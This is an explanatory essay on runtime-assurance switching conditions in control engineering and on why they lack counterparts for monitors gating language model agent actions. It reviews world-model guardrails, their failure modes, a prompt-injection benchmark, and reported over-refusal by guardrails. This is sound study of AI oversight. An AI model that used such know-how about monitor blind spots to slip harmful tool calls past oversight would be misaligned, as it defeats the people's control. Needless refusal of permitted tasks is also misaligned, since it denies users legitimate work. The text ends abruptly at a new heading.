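# Why reachability-based switching conditions lack counterparts for language model agent actions

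## How runtime assurance decides when to switch

Runtime assurance is a way of designing a control system so that unverified software can safely run a dangerous machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and overrides the software before the machine reaches a harmful state. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, ground robots, drones and small power grids. Interest has grown with machine learning, because a neural network can fly or drive very well and still be too large for anyone to prove that it always will.

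The hard part of the design is deciding when the monitor should switch to the fallback. It must switch early enough for the fallback to prevent a crash, but no earlier than necessary, because the other software performs better. For physical machines, control engineers can determine this point precisely by computing where the machine could go next. Researchers now want similar protection for language model agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by choosing actions in software, such as running a command or sending a message, and reading the results. Whether the engineers' method has a counterpart for these agents depends on what it requires.

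### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows the Simplex architecture, a design by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to two practical problems: trying out a new controller on a safety-critical system, and replacing control software while the system keeps running. An untrusted controller does the ordinary work; it performs well, but nobody has verified its behaviour. A backup controller, simple enough to verify, stands ready to take over. A decision module, the monitor proper, reads the state of the machine and determines which of the two has control. (Papers in the field also call the untrusted controller "advanced", "complex" or "high-performance", and the backup "baseline", "safe" or "reversionary".)

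The backup controller does not have to be able to do the main controller's job. A car's backup, for example, may only stop the car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines whose controllers contain large pretrained models, treats this asymmetry as fundamental to the design. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) borrow a comparison with a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The pupil can drive, even erratically, as long as the instructor can still intervene.

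Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a decision module could leave the backup controller in charge all the time. The engineering problem is to leave the untrusted controller in charge for as long as is safe. There is no general-purpose rule for when to switch. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* points out that designers have to work out the rule for each system separately.

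### Unsafe, reachable and recoverable states

Runtime assurance has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent harm. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that checking only whether the next state is harmful may come too late for any correction, because physical machines have inertia. A car heading for a wall three metres away at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. Engineers therefore define three sets to separate states that are harmless for the moment from states that the backup can still rescue.

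The unsafe set contains the states that count as harm, such as a collision or a stall, which the system must never enter. The reachable set contains every state the system could enter within a given time. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system out of the unsafe set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines recoverable states so that if the backup takes over in one, every later state is recoverable too.

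To compute a reachable set one needs a dynamics model, a rule that gives the next state, or the set of possible next states, from the present state and the action. Write it as s′ = f(s, u, w), where s is the present state, u is the command and w is a disturbance, which covers whatever the designers do not control, such as a gust of wind. Let R(s) be the set of all states that f can produce from s in one control period, as u runs over every command the machine can carry out and w over every disturbance the designers allow for. (In a machine that moves continuously, R(s) also has to include the states along the way.) Let K be the recoverable set. The switching condition, the test that decides when control passes to the backup, is then:

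> The untrusted controller keeps control for one more period only if R(s) ⊆ K.

The untrusted controller may continue if even its worst possible command would leave the machine in a state the backup can handle. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the machine starts a period inside K. If R(s) lies wholly inside K, the untrusted controller acts, and the machine ends the period inside K because R(s) includes every state the machine could reach under any command. If some part of R(s) lies outside K, the backup acts instead, and since the machine is still inside K, the backup keeps it there. Either way, the next period also begins inside K. Since K contains no unsafe states, the machine never enters one.

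This argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller works or what it is for. The controller could be excellent, faulty or hostile. A command chosen to cause a crash is the same element of R(s) as an identical command issued through a programming error, and the monitor does not need to distinguish them. This makes the design attractive to people who worry about AI systems whose aims they cannot inspect.

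The guarantee holds for "any controller" only if the controller affects the world solely through the commands in the model. It would not cover a controller that could rewrite the decision module. In the black-box paper, Mehmood and colleagues mention running the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash a shared operating system. The proof also assumes that the dynamics model covers what the machine really does, that the system reads the state correctly and computes the reachable set (or a larger set that contains it) in time, and that there is a moment before the harm when the backup can still act.

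In a more permissive version, the monitor checks only the command that the untrusted controller has actually proposed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for a delivery robot on a pavement two metres wide. It starts from the backup's region of attraction, the states from which the backup provably brings the robot back to stable motion. The robot could still swing into an obstacle while settling onto its path, so the paper removes every state more than one metre from the path. The untrusted controller keeps control if its proposed command is predicted to put the robot in one of the remaining states one period later. This is as safe as the stricter test only if the monitor receives the command before it takes effect and the prediction is right.

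Control can also pass back to the untrusted controller. If it did so as soon as the test succeeded, the system might switch between controllers many times a second, which can destabilise it even when each controller is stable on its own. Jäger and colleagues therefore require the backup to keep control for a minimum time, called a dwell time. In the distributed design of 2020, the backup instead keeps control until the system is far enough inside the recoverable set that no new switch can be necessary for several periods.

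### A car approaching an obstacle

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². The untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the monitor runs its test every 0.1 seconds.

The state consists of the car's gap to the obstacle, g, and its speed, v. A car braking at 5 m/s² from speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a state is recoverable when g is greater than v²/10. At 20 m/s, the gap must be greater than 40 metres.

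Switching at 40 metres would be too late, because the untrusted controller may accelerate for a full period before the next test. In 0.1 seconds at 3 m/s², the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s. It then needs 20.3²/10, or about 41.21 metres, to stop, for a total of about 43.22 metres. While the gap is larger than that, every state the car can reach in the next period is recoverable, and the untrusted controller may continue. Once the gap is smaller, the backup has to brake.

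The switching point is 3.2 metres before the recoverable boundary because the monitor must allow for whatever the untrusted controller might do before the next test. A monitor that receives the proposed command in advance can use a smaller margin. If the command is to hold speed, the car travels 2 metres before the next test and then needs 40 to stop, so the monitor can permit the command down to a gap of 42 metres. The margin also depends on how often the test runs. With one test per second instead of ten, the car could travel 21.5 metres and reach 23 m/s between tests, so the monitor would have to switch at a gap of 74.4 metres.

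All these figures assume that the dynamics model is right. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², in the worst case the backup takes over at 20.3 m/s with 41.2 metres left, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even though the monitor's arithmetic is correct. Designers can include this uncertainty in the model. If they allow for braking as weak as 4 m/s², the switching point moves out to about 53.5 metres, and the guarantee holds again on wet roads. They can treat sensor error the same way. If the measured speed could be 0.5 m/s too low, the car has to switch at 45.3 metres. A car usually has room for the extra distance that a bounded error requires, but if nobody can bound the error, no finite distance is enough to guarantee safety.

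A similar example has a machine-checked proof. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center modelled one drone following another, with a backup that brakes the follower whenever it comes too close. They treated the untrusted controller as a black box, assuming only that the drone's speed stays within fixed bounds. Their general proof rule requires showing that the system starts out safe, that it stays safe and recoverable through every stretch of untrusted control between two sensor readings, and that the backup keeps it safe from any state in which it may have to take over. The proof also required the interval between sensor readings to be no longer than the range of possible speeds divided by the braking rate, a requirement the designers had not started with.

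### Three ways to obtain the condition

Most machines' recoverable sets cannot be written in one line of algebra, as the car's can. Engineers have developed several ways to find these sets or to avoid having to find them.

The most complete method is to compute a safety value function in advance. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to the unsafe set, negative if s is already inside it. The value V(s) is the smallest distance that will occur from s onwards if the controller keeps that minimum as large as possible under worst-case disturbances. If V(s) is 5 metres, the best possible controller can always stay at least 5 metres away from harm. If V(s) is below zero, no controller can prevent harm under those disturbances. The sign of V therefore separates states that some controller can rescue from states that none can, and the size of V gives the margin left before recovery becomes impossible.

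V obeys a recursion that makes it computable, at least in principle:

> V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over u of min over w of V(f(s, u, w)) }

The smallest distance from now on is the lesser of the present distance and the smallest distance from the next state on. The maximum over commands represents the best controller, and the minimum over disturbances represents the worst case. One starts with V = ℓ everywhere and applies the rule until the values stop changing. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type, hence the name Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For the braking car, when braking at 5 m/s² is the best available action, V is g − v²/10, and the switching condition requires V to still be positive after the worst possible period.

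Once V has been computed, the monitor only has to look up a number at runtime, which takes little computation. Computing V can take much more, because the standard method stores a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 values, and four variables would need 100 million. The F-16 model in the black-box paper has 16 variables for one aircraft, which would need 10³² values, far more than any computer can hold. Musau and colleagues describe the approach as attractive for systems with few dimensions but very computationally demanding for others.

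Online reachability avoids the grid by computing only from the current state. In each control period, the monitor takes that state, adds the measurement uncertainty, and propagates the resulting set through the dynamics model over a short horizon. If the resulting tube of states touches the unsafe set or threatens to leave the recoverable set, the backup takes over. Exact reachable sets are rarely available (for many continuous systems the problem is undecidable), so the algorithms compute a larger set of a simple shape, such as a chain of boxes, that is certain to contain the exact one. The monitor may therefore switch unnecessarily, but it will not miss a danger that the model covers. Each step wraps a box around a set that was already too large, so over long horizons the tube can grow until it triggers a switch from almost any state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions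 of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) identifies this wrapping effect and the difficulty of guaranteeing that the computation finishes on time as the main drawbacks.

*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combined advance computation with online computation for an inverted pendulum, a standard test in which a controller balances a pole. The resulting verified region was more than twice as large as an earlier method's, so the untrusted controller could stay in control more often. The algorithm ran on small embedded processors, in what the paper describes as the first real-time demonstration of its kind.

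Black-box Simplex, the design of the 2021 paper, takes online checking furthest, since even the backup needs no verification. The untrusted controller proposes a command, and the backup extends it into a plan that ends in a permanently safe state, such as a standstill. The decision module checks the whole plan against the dynamics model and stores it if it passes. If a later plan fails the check, or the check does not finish in time, the machine carries out the rest of the last stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs, provided the decision module is correct and a safe plan exists at the start.

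Black-box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle, with a backup built from unreliable neural networks. With three aircraft, those networks alone let two planes come within 175 feet of each other, and anything within 500 feet counts as a near miss. Under black-box Simplex, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen, against a required 1,500. These runs involved no uncertainty, so the decision module could simulate each plan instead of computing reachable sets. In a separate case with seven robots and noisy sensors, it computed reachable sets in about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

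The method that needs the least computation shrinks a known recoverable set by the furthest the system could move in one period, which is its maximum rate of change times the time step. If the current state is inside the smaller set, the next state must be inside the original, so the method needs no grid or tube. Mehmood and colleagues use this rule in the 2020 paper, where a function h measures how safe a state is and the backup takes over when h falls below its fastest possible rate of decrease times the period. They design the backup to move towards safer states as fast as it can, because this reduces the margin and leaves the untrusted controller in control for longer.

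In the braking example, h is g − v²/10, and at 20 m/s under full acceleration it falls at 32 metres per second. Multiplying this rate by 0.1 seconds gives a margin of 3.2 metres and a switching point of 43.2 metres, which is slightly too low to be safe because the exact calculation gave 43.224. The result is too low because the car speeds up during the period, so h falls faster at the end than at the start. Using the rate at 20.3 m/s, the car's speed at the end of the period, gives 43.248 metres, which is safe. The rate used has to be a bound for the whole period, not just the rate at the start.

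These methods trade off design effort, computing time and lost performance, and current work combines the methods. Jäger and colleagues (2026) certify many small regions at design time, and the decision module assembles the relevant ones while the robot drives. Each decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. All of these methods, including the black-box design, start with a model of how the machine moves.

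### What happened on small racing cars

Musau and colleagues ran a large test of online reachability on one-tenth-scale cars. The cars drove laps at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s among opponents moving at 0.5 m/s, with and without cones on the track. The three untrusted controllers were one that followed the centre line of the track, one that steered for the widest gap, and a neural network that steered from camera images and was trained to imitate the line follower. The dynamics model had four variables (two for position, one each for speed and heading), and its constants were fitted to measurements of the car.

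Twenty times a second, the decision module computed every position the car could occupy during the next second if the proposed command stayed the same. It had 25 milliseconds to do this, and it computed a coarse set of positions first, then finer ones if time remained. If the set touched a wall, a cone or the predicted path of an opponent, the backup took over. This was a cautious version of the gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped when anything came within half a metre. The untrusted controller regained control only after it had behaved safely for 30 consecutive periods, or 1.5 seconds.

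The collision results come from simulation. Musau and colleagues ran each configuration five times for a minute and reported the percentage of runs with a collision. Converted into numbers of runs, their percentages come to the following:

| Untrusted controller | Runs with a collision, no backup | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
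| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

This is an ideal result for the line follower. The camera network improved a great deal but still crashed in a fifth of its runs. The gap follower got worse, although Musau and colleagues say its collisions decreased. It got worse only at the lowest speed with two opponents, where the collision rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent both with and without cones. One possible reason is that the backup was limited to 0.3 m/s while the opponents drove at 0.5 m/s, so switching to it turned the car into an obstacle.

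These results don't contradict the proof given earlier because, as the experiment's designers acknowledge, the experiment did not meet the proof's conditions. Nobody had verified the backup. The decision module tested only one fixed command, while the strict condition covers all possible commands, and it never checked whether the car would be in a recoverable state at the end of the one-second horizon. The horizon's length substituted for that check, since the car needed about one second to stop from 1.5 m/s. A backup that braked without changing the steering would have stopped roughly within the path already checked, at least among stationary obstacles, but the actual backup steered away from that path. In later runs, a much longer horizon eliminated every collision but gave the backup control far more of the time.

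The computation was fast enough on the real car's small onboard computer. With the 25-millisecond budget, it took around 10 milliseconds on average and missed its deadline in at most 0.03 per cent of periods. Uncertainty was a bigger problem. With an exact model and perfect knowledge of the car's position, the camera network kept control about 80 per cent of the time. Its share fell to 38 per cent when the model's constants could vary by 45 per cent, and to 1.6 per cent when the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors. By then, the area of the predicted tube had grown about 240-fold. The algorithm still returned a correct answer in every period, but that answer was nearly always to switch, so in practice the backup drove the car.

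### When the controller is a language model agent

Using a large AI model as the controller does not in itself change how switching works. The 2026 research agenda for machines with pretrained models retains the Simplex principle and names real-time reachability as a basis for the switching decision. Reachability still applies because a car's motion follows the same mechanics whatever controls it.

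*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the language model as a feedback controller and the surrounding software as its plant, the thing under control. A command is a tool call, an action in software such as running a program, editing a file or sending a message. The state is the contents of the file systems, databases and remote services that the agent can affect. The unsafe set might contain every state in which a company's only copy of its customer records is gone, or in which a stranger has its passwords. The backup might be to stop the agent and call a human.

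Baheri and Wei see two difficulties for the classical methods. Some tool calls are irreversible, and the controller is opaque and gets replaced every few months, so a proof about any particular controller is soon out of date. The opacity looks like the lesser problem, since Simplex exists to make opaque controllers usable. The more serious problem is modeling the plant, the system being controlled. As Baheri and Wei also note, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and related methods start from a dynamical model. In the black-box paper, Mehmood and colleagues could call an accurate model a reasonable assumption because control theory had always assumed one, with a good deal of physics to support it. No comparable body of theory predicts what a shell command will do to a company's servers.

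Recent systems for agents and language models have tended to adopt the architecture of runtime assurance without its formal guarantees. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give in industrial settings, keeps the separation between an untrusted proposer and an independent checker, but states that it does not inherit those guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks the changes agents propose to cloud infrastructure and allows or blocks each one before it runs. The gate reliably enforces its own procedure for admitting changes, but it gives only probabilistic assurance that an admitted change is harmless, and that assurance depends on how well calibrated the underlying judgement is.

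One could conclude that nothing better is possible. The argument would go like this:

1. No adequate dynamics model exists for the software on which agents act.
2. Part of the state is hidden from the monitor.
3. Nobody can usefully compute the reachable set.
4. Some actions do irreversible harm in a single step.

A monitor for a language model agent therefore has to estimate how likely an action is to be harmful, unauthorised or ill-intended, without computing the action's consequences.

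Each premise removes one of the safety proof's four assumptions, but the third premise follows largely from the first two. A reachable set computed with a poor model from a partly known state will either miss dangers or grow as the racing car's tube did. The third premise also holds independently, because no algorithm can decide what is reachable for programs in general, even with a perfect model and a fully visible state.

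The fourth premise would matter even if the other three were false. A car crash is also irreversible, but the car must first travel tens of metres, during which the backup can still act. An agent with permission to delete a database is always one tool call away from the harm. The strict switching condition counts every command the controller could issue, so it would never let that agent act, since the agent's reachable set always contains the deletion. A monitor could instead remove the permission or examine each proposed call before it runs. Examining calls requires a way to tell harmful ones from harmless ones, which leads back to the first three premises.

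Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that a monitor that cannot fully compute an action's consequences has no better basis for judging the action than how it looks. This is far from obvious. A gate can block a deletion outside the project folder without any information about the agent's motives, and Baheri and Wei try to derive a bound on the probability of harm from agents' logs.

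## Predicting what a software action will do

The first premise of that argument is that no adequate dynamics model exists for the software on which agents act. Whether this is true depends on what the model has to supply. A language model can often guess correctly what a command will do, but that is not enough for a switching condition.

A point prediction names one next state, usually the likeliest. A bound is a set of states that is certain to contain the real one. Write F(s, u) for the set that the model gives when the agent proposes tool call u in state s. The model is sound if

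> f(s, u, w) ∈ F(s, u) for every disturbance w that the designers allow for,

and this has to hold in every state and for every call that the monitor may have to judge. The monitor can then allow the call whenever F(s, u) lies inside the recoverable set K. A set that is too large only makes the monitor block some harmless calls, but a set that leaves out a possible state breaks the safety proof.

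Suppose a clean-up script deletes whichever folder a certain variable names. In 999 runs out of 1,000 that is a temporary folder, and in the remaining run it is the user's home folder. A model that always predicts the loss of the temporary folder is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A bound on the script's possible effects must also include the loss of the home folder, so a monitor using that bound would block the script until somebody checked the variable.

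### Why physics gives bounds and software often does not

Engineers can bound a car's motion because the car has few variables, moves continuously and has limited rates of change. Musau and colleagues needed only four variables for their racing cars. Because the motion is continuous, nearly identical states lead to nearly identical results. If the monitor's speed reading is wrong by 0.5 m/s, its prediction of the car's position a tenth of a second later is wrong by about 5 centimetres, so engineers can learn something about every speed between 19 and 20 m/s from a few tests in that range. Rate-of-change margins work because no command can move the car 40 metres in a tenth of a second.

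Software has far more variables. A one-terabyte disk holds eight trillion bits, and the effect of a command may depend on any of them. Similar commands can also have very different effects. In a Unix shell, `rm -r cache/*` empties one folder. With a space before the slash, the command deletes the folder and then starts deleting everything else on the machine. Nobody could predict the second result from a thousand successful tests of the first command.

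Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this kind of sensitivity with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Some edits identified their target by line number, as in "replace lines 40 to 52". When files had shifted by one line since the agent read them, these edits corrupted 99.1 per cent of the files without raising an error.

Software also has no natural speed limits, since one tool call can delete a million files as easily as one. Designers can sometimes add a limit. If a bank lets an agent's account send at most £500 a day, the balance can't fall faster than that, and a monitor can calculate how low it could get, much as it would calculate how close a car could get to an obstacle. Few of the things an agent can damage have such a limit.

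Some effects occur outside the machine. An agent may email a person who then decides what to do, or call a payment service whose owner changed the rules that morning. The designers could treat these responses as part of the disturbance w, but they would need a limit on them. Weather records give a reasonable limit on the gusts a drone will meet, but nothing comparable limits what a stranger may do with a password. F(s, u) would therefore have to include almost every bad outcome, and the monitor would block every message.

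### Running the action in advance

One objection is that software should be easier to predict than a car, because a programming language defines exactly what each instruction does, while measurements of tyre friction are always slightly off. Engineers can also test a command on a copy of the disk before running it for real, which they can't do with a car because they can't copy the road.

This objection is right for self-contained actions. The simplest method is a dry run, in which a program reports what it would do without doing it. For example, the file-copying tool rsync can list every file it would transfer or delete. The list is accurate as long as the folders don't change before the real run. A dry run is available only if the tool's programmers wrote one, and its accuracy depends on how well they wrote it.

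A more general method is to use a sandbox copy, where the monitor runs the tool call on a duplicate of the system and compares the duplicate before and after. Suppose a script renames ten thousand photographs and depends only on the files in the photo folder. If the copy of the folder is complete, the script will do to the originals exactly what it did to the copy, so F(s, u) contains a single state and the prediction is a true bound.

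Suppose an agent wants to free some disk space and proposes to delete a folder called `old`. On the live server, a shared company drive is attached at a subfolder of `old`. The sandbox copies the server's own disk but not the shared drive, so the subfolder is empty there. The command removes only a few stale files in the sandbox, but on the live server it also deletes the contents of the shared drive. The command has the same meaning in both cases, but it runs in different states. Exact semantics gives the function f exactly, but f still needs the complete state s as an input, and part of s may be hidden from the monitor.

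Static analysis examines a command without running it. Althoubi's static verifier for shell commands checks that the command is grammatical, that the program exists on the machine, and that the program accepts the options given. He tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 tools, and four-fifths of the commands were deliberately invalid. The grammar and existence checks caught every error of their kind and never rejected a valid command, because they use the shell's own parser and the machine's own list of programs. The option check relies on help texts, which the verifier can't always parse completely. With all three checks, the verifier caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. All the wrong rejections came from the option check.

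These checks establish only that a command will run as written, so a valid command that deletes the customer database passes. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around the check. Other static analyses do bound a command's effects, but without the values of its variables the bound may be very large. For the clean-up script above, the only sound answer is that it may delete any folder it has permission to delete. That answer is correct but, like the racing car's wide tube of positions, too broad to be much use.

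Checking an action at the moment it is taken narrows the gap between the copy and the live system. In Althoubi's tests, edits that quoted the exact code they were meant to replace never silently changed the wrong place, provided the software refused ambiguous matches. However, only 17.6 per cent of these edits succeeded after the file had changed. A more flexible procedure, which accepts approximate matches under strict conditions, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. *Cordon* (2026) applies a related idea to whole tasks. It groups an agent's local changes and pending effects into a transaction, which is checked before anything irreversible happens. The monitor can then inspect the changes that will take effect instead of a forecast of them. It still can't predict how the recipient of an email will respond, even though it can inspect the message before it is sent.

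Even a correct prediction covers only the action that the monitor tested. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents predictions that a sandbox had verified, and the agents still broke safety rules later in the same tasks.

The first premise is therefore too broad. When a complete copy contains all of an action's inputs and effects, the computer is an excellent dynamics model. The premise is much better supported for actions that reach other people's systems, and agents are useful largely because they can take such actions.

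### Guardrails that predict the next screen

When no faithful copy of the environment exists, a monitor can use a world model, which learns from examples to predict how an environment changes after an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that predicts the replies of online services, the output of terminals and the state of interfaces. *R-WoM* (2025) uses a world model to predict several steps ahead for agents that operate a computer, because many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo. A world model does not need access to the remote system because it relies on what it has learned about similar systems.

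In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for agents that use a desktop computer or a browser. In their motivating example, an agent needs a different version of Python for a project and changes the operating system's own version. The project now runs, but package managers and other services that relied on the old version break, and recovery may require reinstalling the system. A gate that evaluates only the current screen would probably allow the change.

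SafePred works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. A language model receives the action together with a text description of the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven earlier steps and a list of safety policies.
2. The model describes how the screen will change next.
3. It also describes the longer-term effect: whether the task will advance or stall, whether the action creates an irreversible obstacle, and whether the agent is drifting away from its goal.
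4. The same model lists the policies that these outcomes would violate, with its reasons. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score does not exceed a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

The long-term prediction in step 3 is a general description, not a state-by-state simulation, because Chen and colleagues consider multi-step simulation unreliable in changing or hostile interfaces. SafePred also has no backup controller in the Simplex sense, since the agent whose action was rejected writes the replacement.

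Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They used 100 desktop tasks from a benchmark called OS-Harm, and a second benchmark, WASP, in which text planted on web pages tries to redirect the agent. The main rival was HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against written policies without predicting their consequences. The figures are percentages of tasks:

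| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied with policies | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied with policies | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| Policies shown to the agent | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred has the best result in every column, although a language model decided which tasks complied. The evidence on delayed harm, which is the reason for predicting at all, is much weaker and rests on a difference of three tasks. The percentages work out to 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing passwords in plain text. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of them with no guardrail, 41 with HarmonyGuard and all 44 with SafePred. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction, the number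 fell to 41. With a general safety prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 but completed only one task. The paper reports a 35 per cent completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that seems to be the rate for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the completed short-term tasks leaves 11 completions out of 44, compared with 10 with no guardrail.

In another test, several guardrails labelled individual steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for the best guardrail without prediction. A small difference is unsurprising because all the threats in WASP are immediate.

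On a phone, a single tap can send money or delete data. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) first screens the user's instruction and refuses it if it is plainly malicious. A world model then checks each action the agent proposes. It takes the screenshot and the action, describes the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a short reason. An unsafe label ends the task. Yu and colleagues chose words over a predicted image because safety usually depends on what an action accomplishes, and predicting an image takes far more computation.

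The world model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 148,000 examples. Recordings of harmful phone use are scarce, so the training data also includes general safety texts and invented scenarios for 100 popular apps. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt and the agent presses the checkout button. The prediction is that the payment page will open, and the label is "unsafe" because the payment is unauthorised. The prediction is surely right, but whether the label is right depends on what the user authorised by asking for the T-shirt, which can't be determined by predicting the next screen.

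Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 250 phone tasks, 150 of them high-risk. Their main measure is a weighted sum of the share of high-risk tasks the agent completed (0.8) and the share of low-risk tasks it refused (0.2), so lower scores are better. With Qwen3-VL as the agent, SeerGuard lowered the score from 0.347 to 0.135, while a prompt telling the agent to reason about safety lowered it only to 0.317. Based on a calculation from the published scores, the agent completed about 43 per cent of the high-risk tasks without SeerGuard and 13 per cent with it, while its refusals of low-risk tasks rose from almost none to about 17 per cent.

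The world model is less accurate than these results might suggest. It answered 76.2 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for people and 72.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. On 204 recorded phone sessions, it recognised 81 of the 102 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged about 41 of the 102 safe ones. It had the whole recording available, which a gate acting in advance would not have.

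The same tests show that better prediction does not necessarily make a model better at recognising unsafe sessions. An earlier model, trained from the same base model only to predict phone screens, scored 71.4 per cent on questions about the next screen, against the base model's 70.2 per cent. But it recognised only 51.0 per cent of the unsafe sessions, while the base model recognised 63.7 per cent.

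### How errors grow with the horizon

A monitor often has to look more than one action ahead. Most world models do this by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, so an early mistake affects every later step. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step forecast would be entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time. *World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a theoretical bound on the difference between simulated and real reward, which grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the error per step. Because the bound applies to reward, a model could satisfy it and still miss a rare disaster.

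Zhao and colleagues gave seven language models recorded runs from two benchmarks, one of digital office work and one of household tasks in a simulator, and asked whether the current action or a later one would be risky. The models had to predict up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. Their predictions of risk were substantially worse at longer horizons. Overall accuracy could remain fairly high even when a model missed many of the risky cases, because most actions were harmless.

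Errors do not always accumulate this badly. *From Word to World* (2025) tested a fine-tuned language model that simulated several text-based game worlds, and 91 to 96 per cent of its multi-step runs still worked when the researchers replayed them in the real environments. Those worlds have fixed rules and a modest range of objects. In more open-ended environments, the simulations drifted unless the researchers kept correcting them with real observations. A monitor can make such corrections after each action, but it can't observe the result of an action it has not yet allowed.

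More accurate one-step predictions do not reliably lead to better decisions over many steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a simple navigation task. At the longer horizon, plans made with the two versions that had the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions. Three versions is a very small sample, and the two accurate ones also differed from the third in how many past frames they used.

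It is also unclear how much of the benefit of predictive guardrails comes from the predictions. Zhao and colleagues ran four language models as agents with no predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with a gate that blocked actions predicted to have bad outcomes. On the office tasks, the gate raised every agent's safety score by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but the agents used about six times as much text. On the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions. Perhaps any warning, right or wrong, makes an agent more cautious, which would still be useful but would have little to do with a dynamics model.

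### Why average accuracy does not give a bound

An accuracy figure is an average over a set of test cases. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a model that always predicts a harmless outcome is 99 per cent accurate but misses every harmful action. The safety proof requires F(s, u) to contain the real outcome in every case where the monitor relies on it, including cases that appear in no test set. Engineers can extend a car's test results to the cases in between because its behaviour is continuous, but they often cannot do this for software.

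A prediction can also be correct and still leave out the fact that matters. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs an update from an unverified source. "The update will be installed successfully" is a good prediction, but it omits the reason to refuse. Human judges found 86.1 per cent of 3,000 predictions by ten models plausible, but on the unsafe cases the models mentioned only 23 to 38 per cent of the evidence needed for the right decision. In a separate comparison on 240 unsafe cases, GPT-5.6 would have allowed 27 and Claude Opus 4.8 would have allowed 31. Some smaller models would have allowed almost none, but one of them did so by blocking nearly everything, including actions that needed only a question to the user.

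*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 works and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. One reason it gives is that a planner picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes, including actions the model is too optimistic about. A model may be well calibrated on average, so that outcomes assigned a 1 per cent chance occur 1 per cent of the time, and still be badly calibrated on the plans the agent selects. People can also deliberately mislead these predictors, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that a corrupted world model can corrupt the decisions based on it.

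A learned model could output a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. Suppose the set contains the real outcome 99 per cent of the time in tests. If the misses are independent, an agent that makes 100 tool calls has a 63 per cent chance of at least one outcome outside the predicted set. Most of those outcomes may be harmless, and a designer who knew how often they were harmful could still estimate the total risk, although that would be a weaker guarantee than the car's. Baheri and Wei attempt something like this with transition probabilities estimated from logs.

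## Acting when part of the state is hidden

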